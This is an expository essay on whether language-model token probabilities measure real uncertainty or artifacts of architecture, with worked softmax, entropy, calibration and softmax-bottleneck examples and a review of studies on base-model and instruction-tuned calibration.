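# Do Token Probabilities Reflect Model Uncertainty or Architectural Artifacts?

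## How a model produces token probabilities, and what "uncertainty" can mean

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, which typically contains tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. Researchers and developers often read these probabilities as the model's confidence. If "Canberra" gets a probability of 0.95 as the answer to a question about Australia's capital, they take the model to be 95% sure. They may accept that answer automatically but send one with a probability of 0.55 to a human reviewer.

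Whether they are right to do so is in dispute. A token probability is the output of a particular computation, trained on a particular task, and may partly reflect that computation rather than anything the model has learned about Australia. To see how, we need to look at the computation itself and then distinguish the several things "uncertainty" can mean, because they diverge in practice.

### One step of prediction

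Given the context "The capital of Australia is", the model splits the text into tokens and passes them through its layers, which produce a vector of numbers at each position. An operation called attention lets each position draw on earlier ones, so the vector at the last position can carry information from the whole context. This vector is the hidden state, h, and its number of dimensions is the hidden size.

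The output layer is a matrix W with one row per token. A token's raw score, or logit, is the dot product of its row with h, so the full list of logits is z = Wh (some models also add a fixed bias for each token). Hydari and Iqbal (2026) work through the whole computation by hand in *The Token Not Taken* and point out that the rows of W stay fixed once training ends, so only h changes from one context to the next.

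Real hidden sizes run to the thousands, but two dimensions and three tokens are enough for the arithmetic. Let h = (2, 1), and let the rows of W be (1, 0) for "Canberra", (0, 1) for "Sydney" and (1, −2) for "Melbourne". The logits are then 2, 1 and 0. The softmax function exponentiates each logit and divides by the sum:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, they add to 11.11, and the probabilities come out at 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090.

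The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Adding 10 to all three logits leaves the probabilities unchanged, and the odds of "Canberra" over "Sydney" are e¹, about 2.7 to 1, regardless of the third token's logit. But the probability of "Canberra" depends on all the logits, so it falls if another token's logit rises, even when its own stays the same.

The last step picks a token. A greedy decoder takes the most probable one, and a sampling decoder draws at random in proportion to the probabilities. The chosen token joins the context, and the process repeats. Most of the variety in a chatbot's wording comes from this random draw. Everything before the draw is deterministic, as Hydari and Iqbal stress, provided that the weights, the context and the numerical conditions of the computation stay the same.

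Temperature is a number T that divides every logit before the softmax. The resulting distribution is sharper when T is below 1 and flatter when T is above 1.

| Token | Logit | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 2 | 0.867 | 0.665 | 0.506 |
| Sydney | 1 | 0.117 | 0.245 | 0.307 |
| Melbourne | 0 | 0.016 | 0.090 | 0.186 |
| Entropy (nats) | | 0.44 | 0.83 | 1.02 |

The bottom row gives the entropy, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, which measures how spread out the distribution is. It is zero when one token has all the probability and reaches its maximum, here log 3 or about 1.10 nats, when all three are equal. (A nat is the unit that goes with the natural logarithm.)

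*The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) shows that temperature behaves as the table suggests for a single prediction. Raising T never changes the order of the options and always spreads the distribution out, by almost any reasonable measure of spread. This guarantee fails for whole texts. The paper gives a toy model that writes two tokens. The probabilities for the first token are 51% and 49%. If the likelier token is chosen, the probabilities for the second are also 51% and 49%, but otherwise they are 99% and 1%. Lowering the temperature makes the likelier first token more probable, and that token leads to the more uncertain second choice. Over part of the temperature range, total entropy therefore rises as the temperature falls.

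### Loss, logprobs and longer answers

Pretraining adjusts W and all the other weights to lower the cross-entropy loss, averaged over all positions in the training text. The loss at each position is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. For the toy model, the loss is 0.41 nats if the next token is "Canberra" and 2.41 nats if it is "Melbourne".

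Minimizing this loss pushes the model's probabilities toward the frequencies in its training text. Suppose a context occurs many times in that text and continues with "yes" 70% of the time and "no" otherwise. A model that assigns probability q to "yes" and 1 − q to "no" has an average loss of −0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q). This loss is lowest at q = 0.7, where it is 0.61 nats, and rises to 0.76 at q = 0.9. Statisticians call a loss that is minimized by predicting the true frequencies a proper scoring rule. A finite model trained on finite data may not reach that minimum.

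The logarithm of a token probability is its logprob, about −0.41 for "Canberra" in the example. Some companies let programmers see logprobs, but usually only some of them. In *Certain but not Probable?*, Toney-Wails and Wails (2025) could get logprobs for only the 20 most likely tokens at each step from OpenAI and DeepSeek, and they warn that an entropy computed from such a list is probably slightly too low.

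Answers usually run to more than one token. The probability of a sequence is the product of its token probabilities, each conditional on the tokens before it, so three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 give 0.36. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) treats the distribution defined by these products as the model's approximation to the distribution of its training texts, which is a fair description of the training objective. The product shrinks as the sequence gets longer, so a long correct answer can score below a short wrong one. A common fix is to take the n-th root of the product for n tokens, which turns 0.36 into 0.71. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, add that even in multiple-choice tests the measured confidence depends on such choices as which tokens count as the answer.

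The probability of a single token can also mislead readers about where an error is. *Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations* (Wen, Wang et al., 2026) describes a Llama model working through a puzzle about football players who swap positions. The model began its final sentence with "At", at a probability of only 0.252, because "After" (0.222) and "Now" (0.173) would have worked as well, and all three led to the same answer. The mistake came earlier, where the model wrote "left" instead of "right" with a probability of 0.773. A search for errors based on low probabilities would have flagged the harmless "At" instead. Semantic confidence, the total probability of all wordings that express the same answer, avoids this particular problem.

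### Two kinds of uncertainty

A probability of 0.5 can reflect two kinds of uncertainty. Someone about to toss a fair coin should put 0.5 on heads, and further study won't improve that estimate. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from real variability in the outcome. Someone who has forgotten whether the Peace of Westphalia dates from 1648 or 1658 might also put 0.5 on each, but they could look up the answer. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge and which more information could remove. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) makes the same contrast between a coin flip and the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail.

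The coin and the date have the same entropy, 0.69 nats. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) state in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* that entropy is high in both kinds of situation and cannot by itself distinguish them. The usual remedy is to compare several models by taking the entropy of their averaged prediction and subtracting the average of their individual entropies. The difference, a mutual information, counts as epistemic uncertainty. For the coin, every model gives 0.5, so both terms are 0.69 and the difference is zero. For the date, suppose that half of the models assign all their probability to 1648 and half to 1658. The averaged prediction is still 50/50, but each model has zero entropy, so the whole 0.69 is epistemic.

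A single language model answering once provides one distribution and nothing to compare it with. Its token probabilities, however accurate, therefore can't show how much of each of the two kinds of uncertainty is present.

The distinction is also not sharp. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) observes that a coin toss becomes partly predictable to someone who knows the coin's exact physical state, so what counts as aleatoric depends on the chosen model of the situation. A coin of unknown bias involves both kinds of uncertainty. As the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) explains, many tosses reveal the bias, but they don't make the next toss any less random.

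*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) disputes the common definition of epistemic uncertainty as whatever more training data would remove. In Young's counterexample, every training example comes from one situation, where the labels are fair coin flips, but the question is about a second situation, where the label equals a hidden bit. The uncertainty about the bit is a lack of knowledge, since one example from the second situation would reveal it, but any number of further examples from the first would leave it at 50/50. A language model is in a similar position with a fact that doesn't appear in the kind of text it trains on. This is why the definition above uses "more information" where many papers use "more data". Young also proves that disagreement among models can shrink to zero while epistemic uncertainty stays the same, so comparing several models is useful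 but can miss that uncertainty.

### Calibration and discrimination

Measuring entropy or its two parts doesn't establish whether a score reliably indicates that an answer is correct. Two properties matter for this, and people often confuse them.

A score is calibrated if stated probability matches frequency: of the answers that get 0.7, 70% are right. What counts as "right" needs saying. Mattei and Loureiro separate calibration on the next token, where the right token is the one that comes next in the text, from calibration on questions, where the right answer is the correct one. The standard summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts answers into M bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the bin's share of the N answers:

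ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / N) · |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Discrimination is how well the score ranks right answers above wrong ones, regardless of the scores' absolute values. It is usually measured by the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The AUROC equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Perfect ranking gives 1 and random ranking gives 0.5.

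Six answers, three right and three wrong, show how far the two can separate.

| Answer | Right? | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| 2 | yes | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| 3 | yes | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| 4 | no | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| 5 | no | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| 6 | no | 0.94 | 0.50 |
| ECE | | 0.465 | 0 |
| AUROC | | 1 | 0.5 |

Score A is very overconfident, with a mean of 0.965 when only half of the answers are right. But it ranks every right answer above every wrong one, so a cut-off at 0.965 separates them perfectly. Score B has no calibration error, but it can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) warns about this limitation of ECE. The Brier score, the mean squared gap between confidence and outcome, reflects both calibration and how well a score separates right answers from wrong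 ones. Here B has the better Brier score, 0.25 against 0.45 for A (lower is better).

The value is 0.465 when all of Score A's answers fall into one bin from 0.9 to 1, but it would be 0.485 if each bin were narrow enough to hold only one answer. The difference is small here, but Gillis and Trappenberg, as well as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, list this dependence on binning as a persistent defect of the measure.

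Temperature scaling improves calibration without changing the ranking, at least when there are two options. *Lev-3B* (2026), which fits a single temperature to a small model that makes decisions about computer logs, notes that no positive temperature can change accuracy or AUROC on a two-option task. For example, if we treat Score A as a set of two-option probabilities, a temperature of 100 moves its six scores to between 0.507 and 0.511. The ECE drops below 0.01 and the AUROC stays at 1. With three or more options, temperature still preserves the order of the options within a question, but it can change the ranking of top probabilities across questions.

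Calibration and discrimination also separate in real models. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) found high ECE together with strong discrimination in open models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and GLM-4 families, and traced the miscalibration to overly sharp distributions. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026), three confidence signals had similar ECEs (0.036, 0.043 and 0.037), but a signal based on behavioral consensus had more than twice the resolution of stated confidence. Resolution is the part of the Brier score that reflects how far success rates differ between high and low scores. The ratio is rough because the pooled figures cover somewhat different questions for each signal.

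Researchers disagree about whether to report calibration or AUROC, which measures only how well scores rank answers. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful for deployment because it ignores whether confidence scores match actual accuracy. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) prefers AUROC because the signals it studies have unreliable scales, which a ranking does not need. The choice depends largely on the use. A ranking is enough to pick the worst tenth of answers for review, but weighing a 5% chance of error against its consequences requires calibrated probabilities. Developers publish little that would help with either task. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the technical reports and model cards of nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found that none reported calibration.

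### When a probability is an artifact

An architectural artifact is a feature of the probabilities that comes from how the model is built or run rather than from what it has learned about the question. As a working test, a probability shows an artifact if it changes when something irrelevant to the question changes, or if it stays the same when the model's knowledge changes.

Temperature is the clearest example of the first half. Going from T = 1 to T = 2 lowered the probability of "Canberra" from 0.665 to 0.506 without changing the model's knowledge of Australia. Rounding is a less visible example. Hydari and Iqbal list numerical precision, and the other requests a server processes in the same batch, among the things that can slightly change token probabilities for an identical prompt. The order of the options in a multiple-choice question is also irrelevant, since Canberra is the capital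 whether it is option A or option C. An example of the second half would be further training that teaches a model a date it lacked but leaves the probability of the correct year at 0.5. The second half applies only to epistemic uncertainty, because a probability that stays at 0.5 is correct for a fair coin.

The size and cause of the movement both matter. A change in the fourth decimal place will rarely alter a decision. A preference for option A might come from habits in the training text, which would make it a flaw in the probability but not an architectural one. To attribute the preference to the output layer or the number format, someone has to change that component and measure the effect. The test also misses some failures. Toney-Wails and Wails asked DeepSeek-Chat to roll a six-sided die and then to roll a fair one, and the mean probability of its chosen face rose from 0.3 to 0.593.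 The word "fair" is relevant, but it should have moved the probability toward 0.167.

There are three competing views of what token probabilities mean. The first is that they reflect what the model has learned, since the training loss rewards matching true frequencies and, according to Mattei and Loureiro's summary of earlier work, models are fairly well calibrated just after pretraining. The second is that the output layer distorts them, because a hidden state much smaller than the vocabulary cannot express every distribution. Godey and Artzi (2026) describe this limit, usually called the softmax bottleneck, in *Copy-Paste Language Models*. The third is that they measure how likely a piece of text is to come next, which differs from what users take them to measure. For example, GPT-4.1 can assign a probability of 0.999 to "Heads" when Toney-Wails and Wails ask it to flip a fair coin.

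## The view that token probabilities record what the model has learned

The case for reading token probabilities as knowledge starts from the training loss, which is higher when a model's probabilities differ from the true frequencies. A long training run should therefore remove most of the differences. If so, a base model, which has had only pretraining, will be calibrated even though nobody trained it for calibration. The argument is simple for a single token but much harder for an answer that a model can word in many ways, and a detailed account of how it might extend to such answers appeared only in 2025.

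### What the loss rewards

In the earlier example of a context that continues with "yes" 70% of the time, the log loss was lowest at a stated probability of 0.7. The same holds for any frequency. If a model gives its answers to a group of questions a probability of q, and a fraction p of them are right, the average log loss, counting each answer simply as right or wrong, is

L(q) = −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q)

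The slope of this curve is −p/q + (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is zero only at q = p. The curve bends upward everywhere, so that point is its minimum.

Suppose a model assigns 70% probability to answers that are right 60% of the time. Lowering its confidence to 60% would reduce its loss by about 0.023 nats per question, from 0.696 to 0.673, even if it learned no new facts. The possible reduction shrinks quickly as the gap narrows. If the answers were right 67% of the time, it would be only 0.002 nats. Training therefore corrects large errors in confidence strongly and small ones weakly, so the argument supports approximate calibration at best.

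The argument assumes that a model reaches the lowest possible loss, which no real model does. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) shows that calibration doesn't require this, so even a model that knows very little can be calibrated. A predictor is perfectly calibrated exactly when no remapping of its outputs, such as replacing every 0.7 with 0.6, lowers its expected loss. If the predictor is calibrated, the cases to which it gives 0.7 come true 70% of the time, and any other number would raise the expected loss. If it is not, replacing each output with the actual frequency lowers the loss.

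A simple remapping can improve some models' probabilities even after perfect training. Błasiok and colleagues give the example of logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve, on two overlapping groups. One group is spread evenly from −3 to 1 and the other from −1 to 3. Between −1 and 1 the true probability is flat at 0.5, but the fitted curve climbs steadily, so most of its outputs there are wrong. A remapping would help, but logistic regression cannot express one. Deep networks can, because a few extra layers are enough to carry out a simple remapping. Błasiok and colleagues therefore expect a well-trained network to have made such improvements already. They prove this for an idealized form of training that penalizes complexity, and offer it as a heuristic for ordinary networks.

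The reductions in loss must also carry over to new data. On this account, an earlier generation of image classifiers was badly calibrated because developers trained them until they fitted small datasets perfectly, and low loss on those datasets no longer meant low loss elsewhere. Many language models make only about one pass through their huge training sets, which largely avoids the problem.

Multiple-choice questions allow a direct test, because a single token can be the whole answer. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) gave Anthropic models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters questions with lettered options and measured the probability of each letter. The largest models were well calibrated across a wide range of tasks. Calibration improved with model size and when the prompt included solved examples, but it got clearly worse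 when "none of the above" replaced one of the options. The other standard early evidence is OpenAI's GPT-4 Technical Report (2023), which Błasiok and colleagues cite as evidence that language models are well calibrated. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) notes that the report also showed calibration error rising after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow instructions.

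An earlier paper, *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (Jiang, Araki and colleagues, 2020), found that the probabilities of the older models T5, BART and GPT-2 were poorly calibrated on question answering.

### One answer, many wordings

Kadavath and colleagues stress that the model has to see the options. Without them they would not expect calibration, since "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" are the same answer and split the probability between them. Suppose a model assigns these probabilities to complete answers when someone asks for the capital of France:

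| Answer as written | Probability |
|---|---|
| Paris | 0.40 |
| It's Paris | 0.25 |
| The capital of France is Paris | 0.20 |
| Paris, France | 0.05 |
| Lyon | 0.06 |
| Marseille | 0.04 |

The four wordings of "Paris" have a combined probability of 0.90. The most likely one has a probability of only 0.40, which would suggest serious doubt if taken alone. The probability of a string is a lower bound on the probability of the answer it expresses, and the bound gets looser as the number of natural wordings grows.

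*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) named this problem and showed that it can make a model choose wrongly. One example question asks what someone should use to submerge himself in water, and the options include "whirlpool bath" and "puddle". A language model puts much of its probability on "bathtub", which is right but not on the list. "Whirlpool bath" is a rare phrase, so it gets little of what remains. Similarly, GPT-3 gives "USA" a higher probability than "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but gives "U.S. of A." a lower one.

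Their remedy divides each option's probability after the question by its probability after a neutral lead-in such as "the answer is:", so that an option no longer scores low merely because its wording is rare. With the largest GPT-3 model, this raised accuracy from 61.0% to 66.7% on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, and from 33.2% to 58.0% on OpenBookQA, a set of school science questions. On HellaSwag, where the task is to choose the best continuation of a passage, accuracy fell from 57.6% to 53.5%.

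Higher accuracy alone doesn't show that competition between wordings was the cause, so Holtzman and colleagues also removed the competition. They reversed questions about causes and effects so that the model scored the same sentence after different beginnings. Before the reversal, "it was 3 AM" and "it was 3:30AM" had log-probabilities of about −16 and −20 as reasons why a bar closed, which made the first roughly 55 times as probable as the second. After the reversal, the sentence about the bar closing scored about −12 with either wording.

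This shows that wording strongly affects string probabilities. Holtzman and colleagues also call competition the primary cause of poor accuracy, but their results support that claim less well. Across eight model sizes, plain probability scoring did better on the reversed questions for four, equally well for one and worse for three, including the largest.

Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, worked out when competition between strings with the same meaning can change a model's answer. If a model gives two listed options probabilities of 0.55 and 0.35, only 0.10 is left for all other strings. Even if synonyms of the second option held all of that, its total would be 0.45 and it would still lose. When the prompt included the options and two solved examples, competition could have changed at most 5% of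 instruction-tuned models' answers. Including the options also lowered accuracy for some models trained only on next-token prediction. Competition therefore makes string probabilities unreliable as measures of confidence, but it explains only some of the wrong answers.

Open questions have no list of options, so the natural solution is to add up the probabilities of different wordings of the same answer. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) do this in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. They sample ten answers to a question and group them by meaning, putting two answers together if a second language model judges that each implies the other. They then add up the probabilities within each group and compute the entropy over groups. In the France example, the entropy is 1.48 nats over strings and 0.39 over meanings, so nearly three quarters of the apparent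 uncertainty is about phrasing.

Across 30 combinations of model and task, semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790, against 0.691 for entropy over strings. A version that ignores token probabilities and counts how many samples fall in each group did about as well. The grouping can fail, as when it separated "1998" from "1 October 1998" and the method indicated uncertainty where there was probably none. Farquhar and colleagues also don't expect the method to catch errors that a model learned from its training data and repeats consistently, and they don't try to separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty.

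### Calibration on meanings

Semantic entropy ranks answers well, but badly calibrated probabilities can still produce a good ranking. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) asked whether the summed probabilities are also well calibrated, and why they would be.

Their central tool is a collapsing function, B, which takes a question x and a written answer z and returns one of K classes. The probability of a class is the sum over all the strings in it:

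π(k) = Σ p(z | x), over all z with B(x, z) = k

In the France example, B sends four of the strings to the class "Paris", and the class probabilities are 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04. The semantic confidence for the question is the largest of these, 0.90. The model counts as right if that top class matches the reference answer. It is B-confidence-calibrated if, for every value c,

P(top class is right | semantic confidence = c) = c

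The definition doesn't require B to group answers by meaning. B could group them by length or first letter instead, and a model could be well calibrated under one grouping and poorly calibrated under another. When each answer is a single letter, B has nothing to merge, and the definition reduces to the multiple-choice calibration that Kadavath and colleagues measured.

The loss argument is harder to apply to language models than to image classifiers. An image classifier outputs its confidence as a number that training can adjust directly, whereas a language model's 0.90 for "Paris" is spread over many strings, which it writes one token at a time. Nakkiran and colleagues address this difficulty in three steps, and only the first has a complete proof.

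That first step connects calibration to a particular change to the model, which multiplies the probability of every string in the top class by eᵗ and then rescales so that the total is one again. The size of t may depend only on the semantic confidence. For a model that is 70% confident and right 60% of the time, the best choice is t = −0.44. This multiplies the top class by 0.643, which turns 0.70 into 0.45. The other classes keep their 0.30, and rescaling gives 0.60 and 0.40. The loss again falls by 0.023 nats per question, however many wordings there are, because wordings of the same answer keep their relative shares.

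In general, for questions with confidence c and accuracy a, the change in loss is

−a·t + log(1 − c + c·eᵗ)

At t = 0 the slope of this expression is c − a, and the curve is convex, so t = 0 minimizes the loss exactly when confidence equals accuracy. The theorem states that a model is B-confidence-calibrated if and only if no change of this kind lowers its loss, a property called local loss optimality. The equivalence holds for every model, every B and every set of questions. Nakkiran and colleagues also prove an approximate version, in which nearly calibrated models are nearly locally loss-optimal and vice versa.

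The next step is to assume that pretraining leaves no "easy wins", meaning that the model has already learned any change that would lower the loss and be easy to learn. A theorem about slightly enlarged networks partly supports this assumption, but nobody has proved the assumption for real language models. For the argument to work, the assumption must also hold separately on each set of questions, even though no one pretrains a model on trivia questions alone.

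A language model can only adjust its next-token probabilities, so it has to make the change token by token. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that the right adjustment multiplies each token's probability by 1 + (eᵗ − 1)·g and then rescales, where g is the probability that an answer continuing with that token will fall in the top class. In the 70% example, a token that always leads to the top answer gets a factor of 0.643, and one that never does gets a factor of 1. The word "The", if it leads to the top answer 70% of the time, gets 0.75. To apply these factors, the model needs some internal estimate of which answer it will give, even before the first token. The proof shows that a small circuit can compute the adjustment from such estimates, but not that gradient descent will find that circuit.

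Together, these steps lead to the conjecture that a base model will be calibrated on meanings if it can predict, from the question alone, how its own answers will be distributed. It doesn't have to identify the correct answer. A model that often gets history questions wrong could still be perfectly calibrated on them if it predicted that its answers would vary widely and they did. Researchers can therefore test the condition without an answer key.

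### Three predictions and 650 experiments

The conjecture predicts that base models are calibrated when they answer directly. It gives no reason to expect calibration after reinforcement learning or similar training, which replaces the log loss with a different objective. It also predicts poorer calibration with chain of thought, where the model writes out its reasoning before the answer, because a model usually can't predict the result of a hard calculation before doing it.

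Nakkiran and colleagues tested this on models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used two sets of mathematics problems (the grade-school GSM8K and the harder OpenMathInstruct-2) and two sets of factual questions (TriviaQA and SimpleQA). The models answered in a word or phrase, in a full sentence or, for mathematics only, with chain of thought. For each question, they put five solved examples in the prompt and drew 50 answers at temperature 1. They grouped the answers by string matching where that was enough and with another language model otherwise. They ran more than 650 experiments and measured error with a smoothed version of ECE.

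Nearly all the base models, including those below a billion parameters, were well calibrated when they answered directly, in a phrase or a sentence. More accurate base models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones. The lack of a size effect differs from Kadavath and colleagues' multiple-choice results but fits the theory, in which size plays no direct part. The SimpleQA result is notable because its creators chose questions that were hard for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, and a model with the same gaps in knowledge could easily have been overconfident on them.

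The Qwen3 models on OpenMathInstruct-2 show the pattern in numbers:

| Calibration error | 4B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, phrase | 0.018 | 0.017 | 0.030 |
| Base, sentence | 0.017 | 0.031 | 0.024 |
| Base, chain of thought | 0.230 | 0.203 | 0.202 |
| Instruction-tuned, phrase | 0.941 | 0.947 | 0.951 |
| Instruction-tuned, sentence | 0.490 | 0.507 | 0.504 |
| Instruction-tuned, chain of thought | 0.099 | 0.126 | 0.154 |

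The calibration errors near 0.95 need some caution. An overconfident model's calibration error can't be much larger than its error rate, so these models must have been almost certain of their answers and right only about 5% of the time. Nakkiran and colleagues report that Qwen models often wrote out their reasoning when asked for a single word, and the researchers discarded such responses on mathematics questions. Some of the error may therefore come from an awkward prompt and a skewed selection of answers. Chain of thought reduced the error of the instruction-tuned models, though it raised that of the base models.

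Comparing models within one family gives better evidence about the cause. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, one with supervised fine-tuning, and one with an additional stage called direct preference optimization. Supervised fine-tuning trains on example answers with the same log loss as pretraining, while direct preference optimization trains the model to favor preferred responses over rejected ones. The model with direct preference optimization was badly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. This suggests that the training objective is the cause, as the theory predicts, though the evidence comes from a single model family. Nakkiran and colleagues' abstract for the ICLR conference attributes the miscalibration to instruction tuning in general, a broader claim than this comparison supports.

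Other studies differ on how consistently instruction tuning worsens calibration. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports significantly worse calibration in instruction-tuned models, while *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) found worse calibration in five of eight pairs and the opposite in three. The second study also measured an ECE of 0.220 for the base model Qwen2.5-3B. This result doesn't directly contradict Nakkiran and colleagues, because the study used the probability of the generated string rather than of its meaning.

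The failure with chain of thought is in some ways mild, because base models that reasoned first on GSM8K were *under*confident. If 30 of 50 attempts at a problem end in 18 and the rest scatter, the semantic confidence is 0.6. That is too low as a probability, since the most common answer is almost always right.

In the most direct test of the conjecture, Nakkiran and colleagues trained a LoRA adapter, a small add-on to the model, for each of five Qwen2.5 base models and each answer style. The adapter learned to predict from the question alone which answers the model would give. Calibration was good where the adapter predicted well and poor where it predicted badly, which happened with chain of thought and with the smallest model answering in sentences. This correlation rests on 15 points from one dataset, and much of it comes from the difference between chain of thought and direct answers.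 It fits the proposed mechanism, but something else about long reasoning could produce the same pattern.

*Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* also notes that these findings concern short answers, and that it was still an open question whether they extend to long ones in which each step depends on the last. The computation needed is another limit. Even 50 sampled answers to one question give only a rough estimate of confidence, with a standard error of about 0.065 when the estimate is 0.7.

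### Averages and single answers

Calibration is an average over a set of questions. Even if a base model is perfectly calibrated on that set and assigns 70% probability to its answer to one question, a user can't conclude that the answer has a 70% chance of being right in any sense specific to that question.

For example, the model might have a semantic confidence of 0.7 on 1,000 questions, half about large countries and half about small ones. If it is right 90% of the time on large countries and 50% of the time on small ones, it is right 70% of the time overall, so it is calibrated. But someone who asks only about small countries will find it badly overconfident, which they couldn't tell from the overall figure.

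The loss argument partly answers this objection. By giving 0.9 to the first half and 0.5 to the second, the model would lower its loss by about 0.10 nats per question, more than four times the reduction in the earlier example. Nakkiran and colleagues extend their theorem to such cases. They expect calibration within each group if the model can recognize which group a question belongs to and can predict its own answers there. The guarantee therefore covers finer groups as the model learns to make finer distinctions, but it doesn't cover distinctions the model can't make, which may be the ones that matter to a particular user.

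The same example shows why calibration alone is weak evidence of knowledge. Błasiok and colleagues point out that a predictor which always gives the average is calibrated, even though it doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones, like Score B in the earlier six-answer example. The log loss rewards separating them, so the view doesn't have to rest on calibration alone.

Some errors will also remain however long a model trains on the same text. If the usual answer to a question in the training text is a popular misconception, the loss is lowest when the model gives that misconception a high probability. Nakkiran and colleagues accept this and expect poor calibration on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, but they did not test it. Kadavath and colleagues tested it with lettered options and found that their largest models were well calibrated. The two positions are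 compatible if seeing the correct answer among the options is enough to steer a model away from the misconception, but an open question does not include a list of options.

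## The view that the output layer distorts the probabilities

The argument from the training loss works only if a network can express the probabilities that minimize the loss. Błasiok and colleagues' example of a model that stays wrong after perfect training was a logistic regression. Zucchet, Lee and Linderman point out in *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (2026) that the last step of a language model is also a logistic regression. The layers below it can compute complicated functions of the context, but they pass their results to the output layer only through the hidden state, which has far fewer dimensions than the vocabulary has tokens. On the second view, the output layer therefore can't represent many distributions exactly, and part of what looks like uncertainty is a by-product of that layer.

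### From a line to a circle

The smallest example has a hidden size of 1 and three tokens with weights 1, 0 and −1. If the hidden state is the number h, the logits are h, 0 and −h, and the probability of the middle token is

p = 1 / (1 + eʰ + e⁻ʰ)

The sum eʰ + e⁻ʰ is at least 2, so p is at most 1/3. It reaches 1/3 only at h = 0, where all three tokens tie. At any other h, one of the outer tokens is more likely than the middle token, so the middle token can never be the single most likely one.

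Suppose that in some context the true probabilities are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. The model's loss is lowest at h = 0, which gives each token a probability of 1/3 and a loss of 1.10 nats, compared with 0.95 for the true distribution. Training can't remove this 0.15-nat difference. A user would take the output to mean that the model had no information about which token comes next, even if the layers below had computed the exact probabilities.

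Because 0 is the average of 1 and −1, the middle token's logit is always the average of the other two, so it can never exceed both. A second dimension solves this for the top token, as Godey and Artzi prove in *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) by placing the tokens at different points on a circle. For example, twelve tokens could sit at the hours of a clock face, with a hidden state of length α pointing at twelve o'clock. Each token's logit is then α times the cosine of its angle from twelve, so the token at twelve has the highest. Its probability is 1/12 at α = 0 and rises smoothly toward 1, passing 0.65 at α = 10 and 0.97 at α = 30. The same works for any other token and any number of tokens. Since the likeliest of V tokens always has a true probability of at least 1/V, a hidden size of 2 can bring the top token's probability arbitrarily close to the correct value in every context.

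When the token at twelve has a probability of 0.65 in this construction, its two neighbors get 0.17 each because of their positions, whatever words they are. The tokens at twelve and six can never both have high probabilities. Their logits are opposite numbers, so one rises only if the other falls, and the smaller of their two probabilities never exceeds 1/12.

### The theorem

Yang, Dai and colleagues (2017) showed in *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* that some errors are unavoidable when the hidden size is too small for the language. The logits for all contexts form a matrix L = HWᵀ, with one row for each context and one column for each token. H contains the hidden states and has D columns, where D is the hidden size, and W contains the output layer's weights. The rank of a matrix is the smallest number of rows needed to build all its rows by scaling and adding. Every row of L is a combination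 of the D rows of Wᵀ, so the rank of L is at most D, however many contexts and tokens there are.

The softmax turns logits into log-probabilities by subtracting the same number from every entry in a row. This amounts to subtracting a multiple of the row of all ones, which raises the rank by at most one, so the log-probabilities have rank at most D + 1. If the matrix A of true log-probabilities has a higher rank than that, the model's matrix can't equal it, and at least one context must get a wrong distribution. Better layers below would not help, since they affect only H.

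In the example on a line, D + 1 is 2. If three contexts each give a probability of 0.6 to a different token and 0.2 to each of the other two, they form a matrix of rank 3, so the model must get at least one of them wrong, whatever weights the tokens have.

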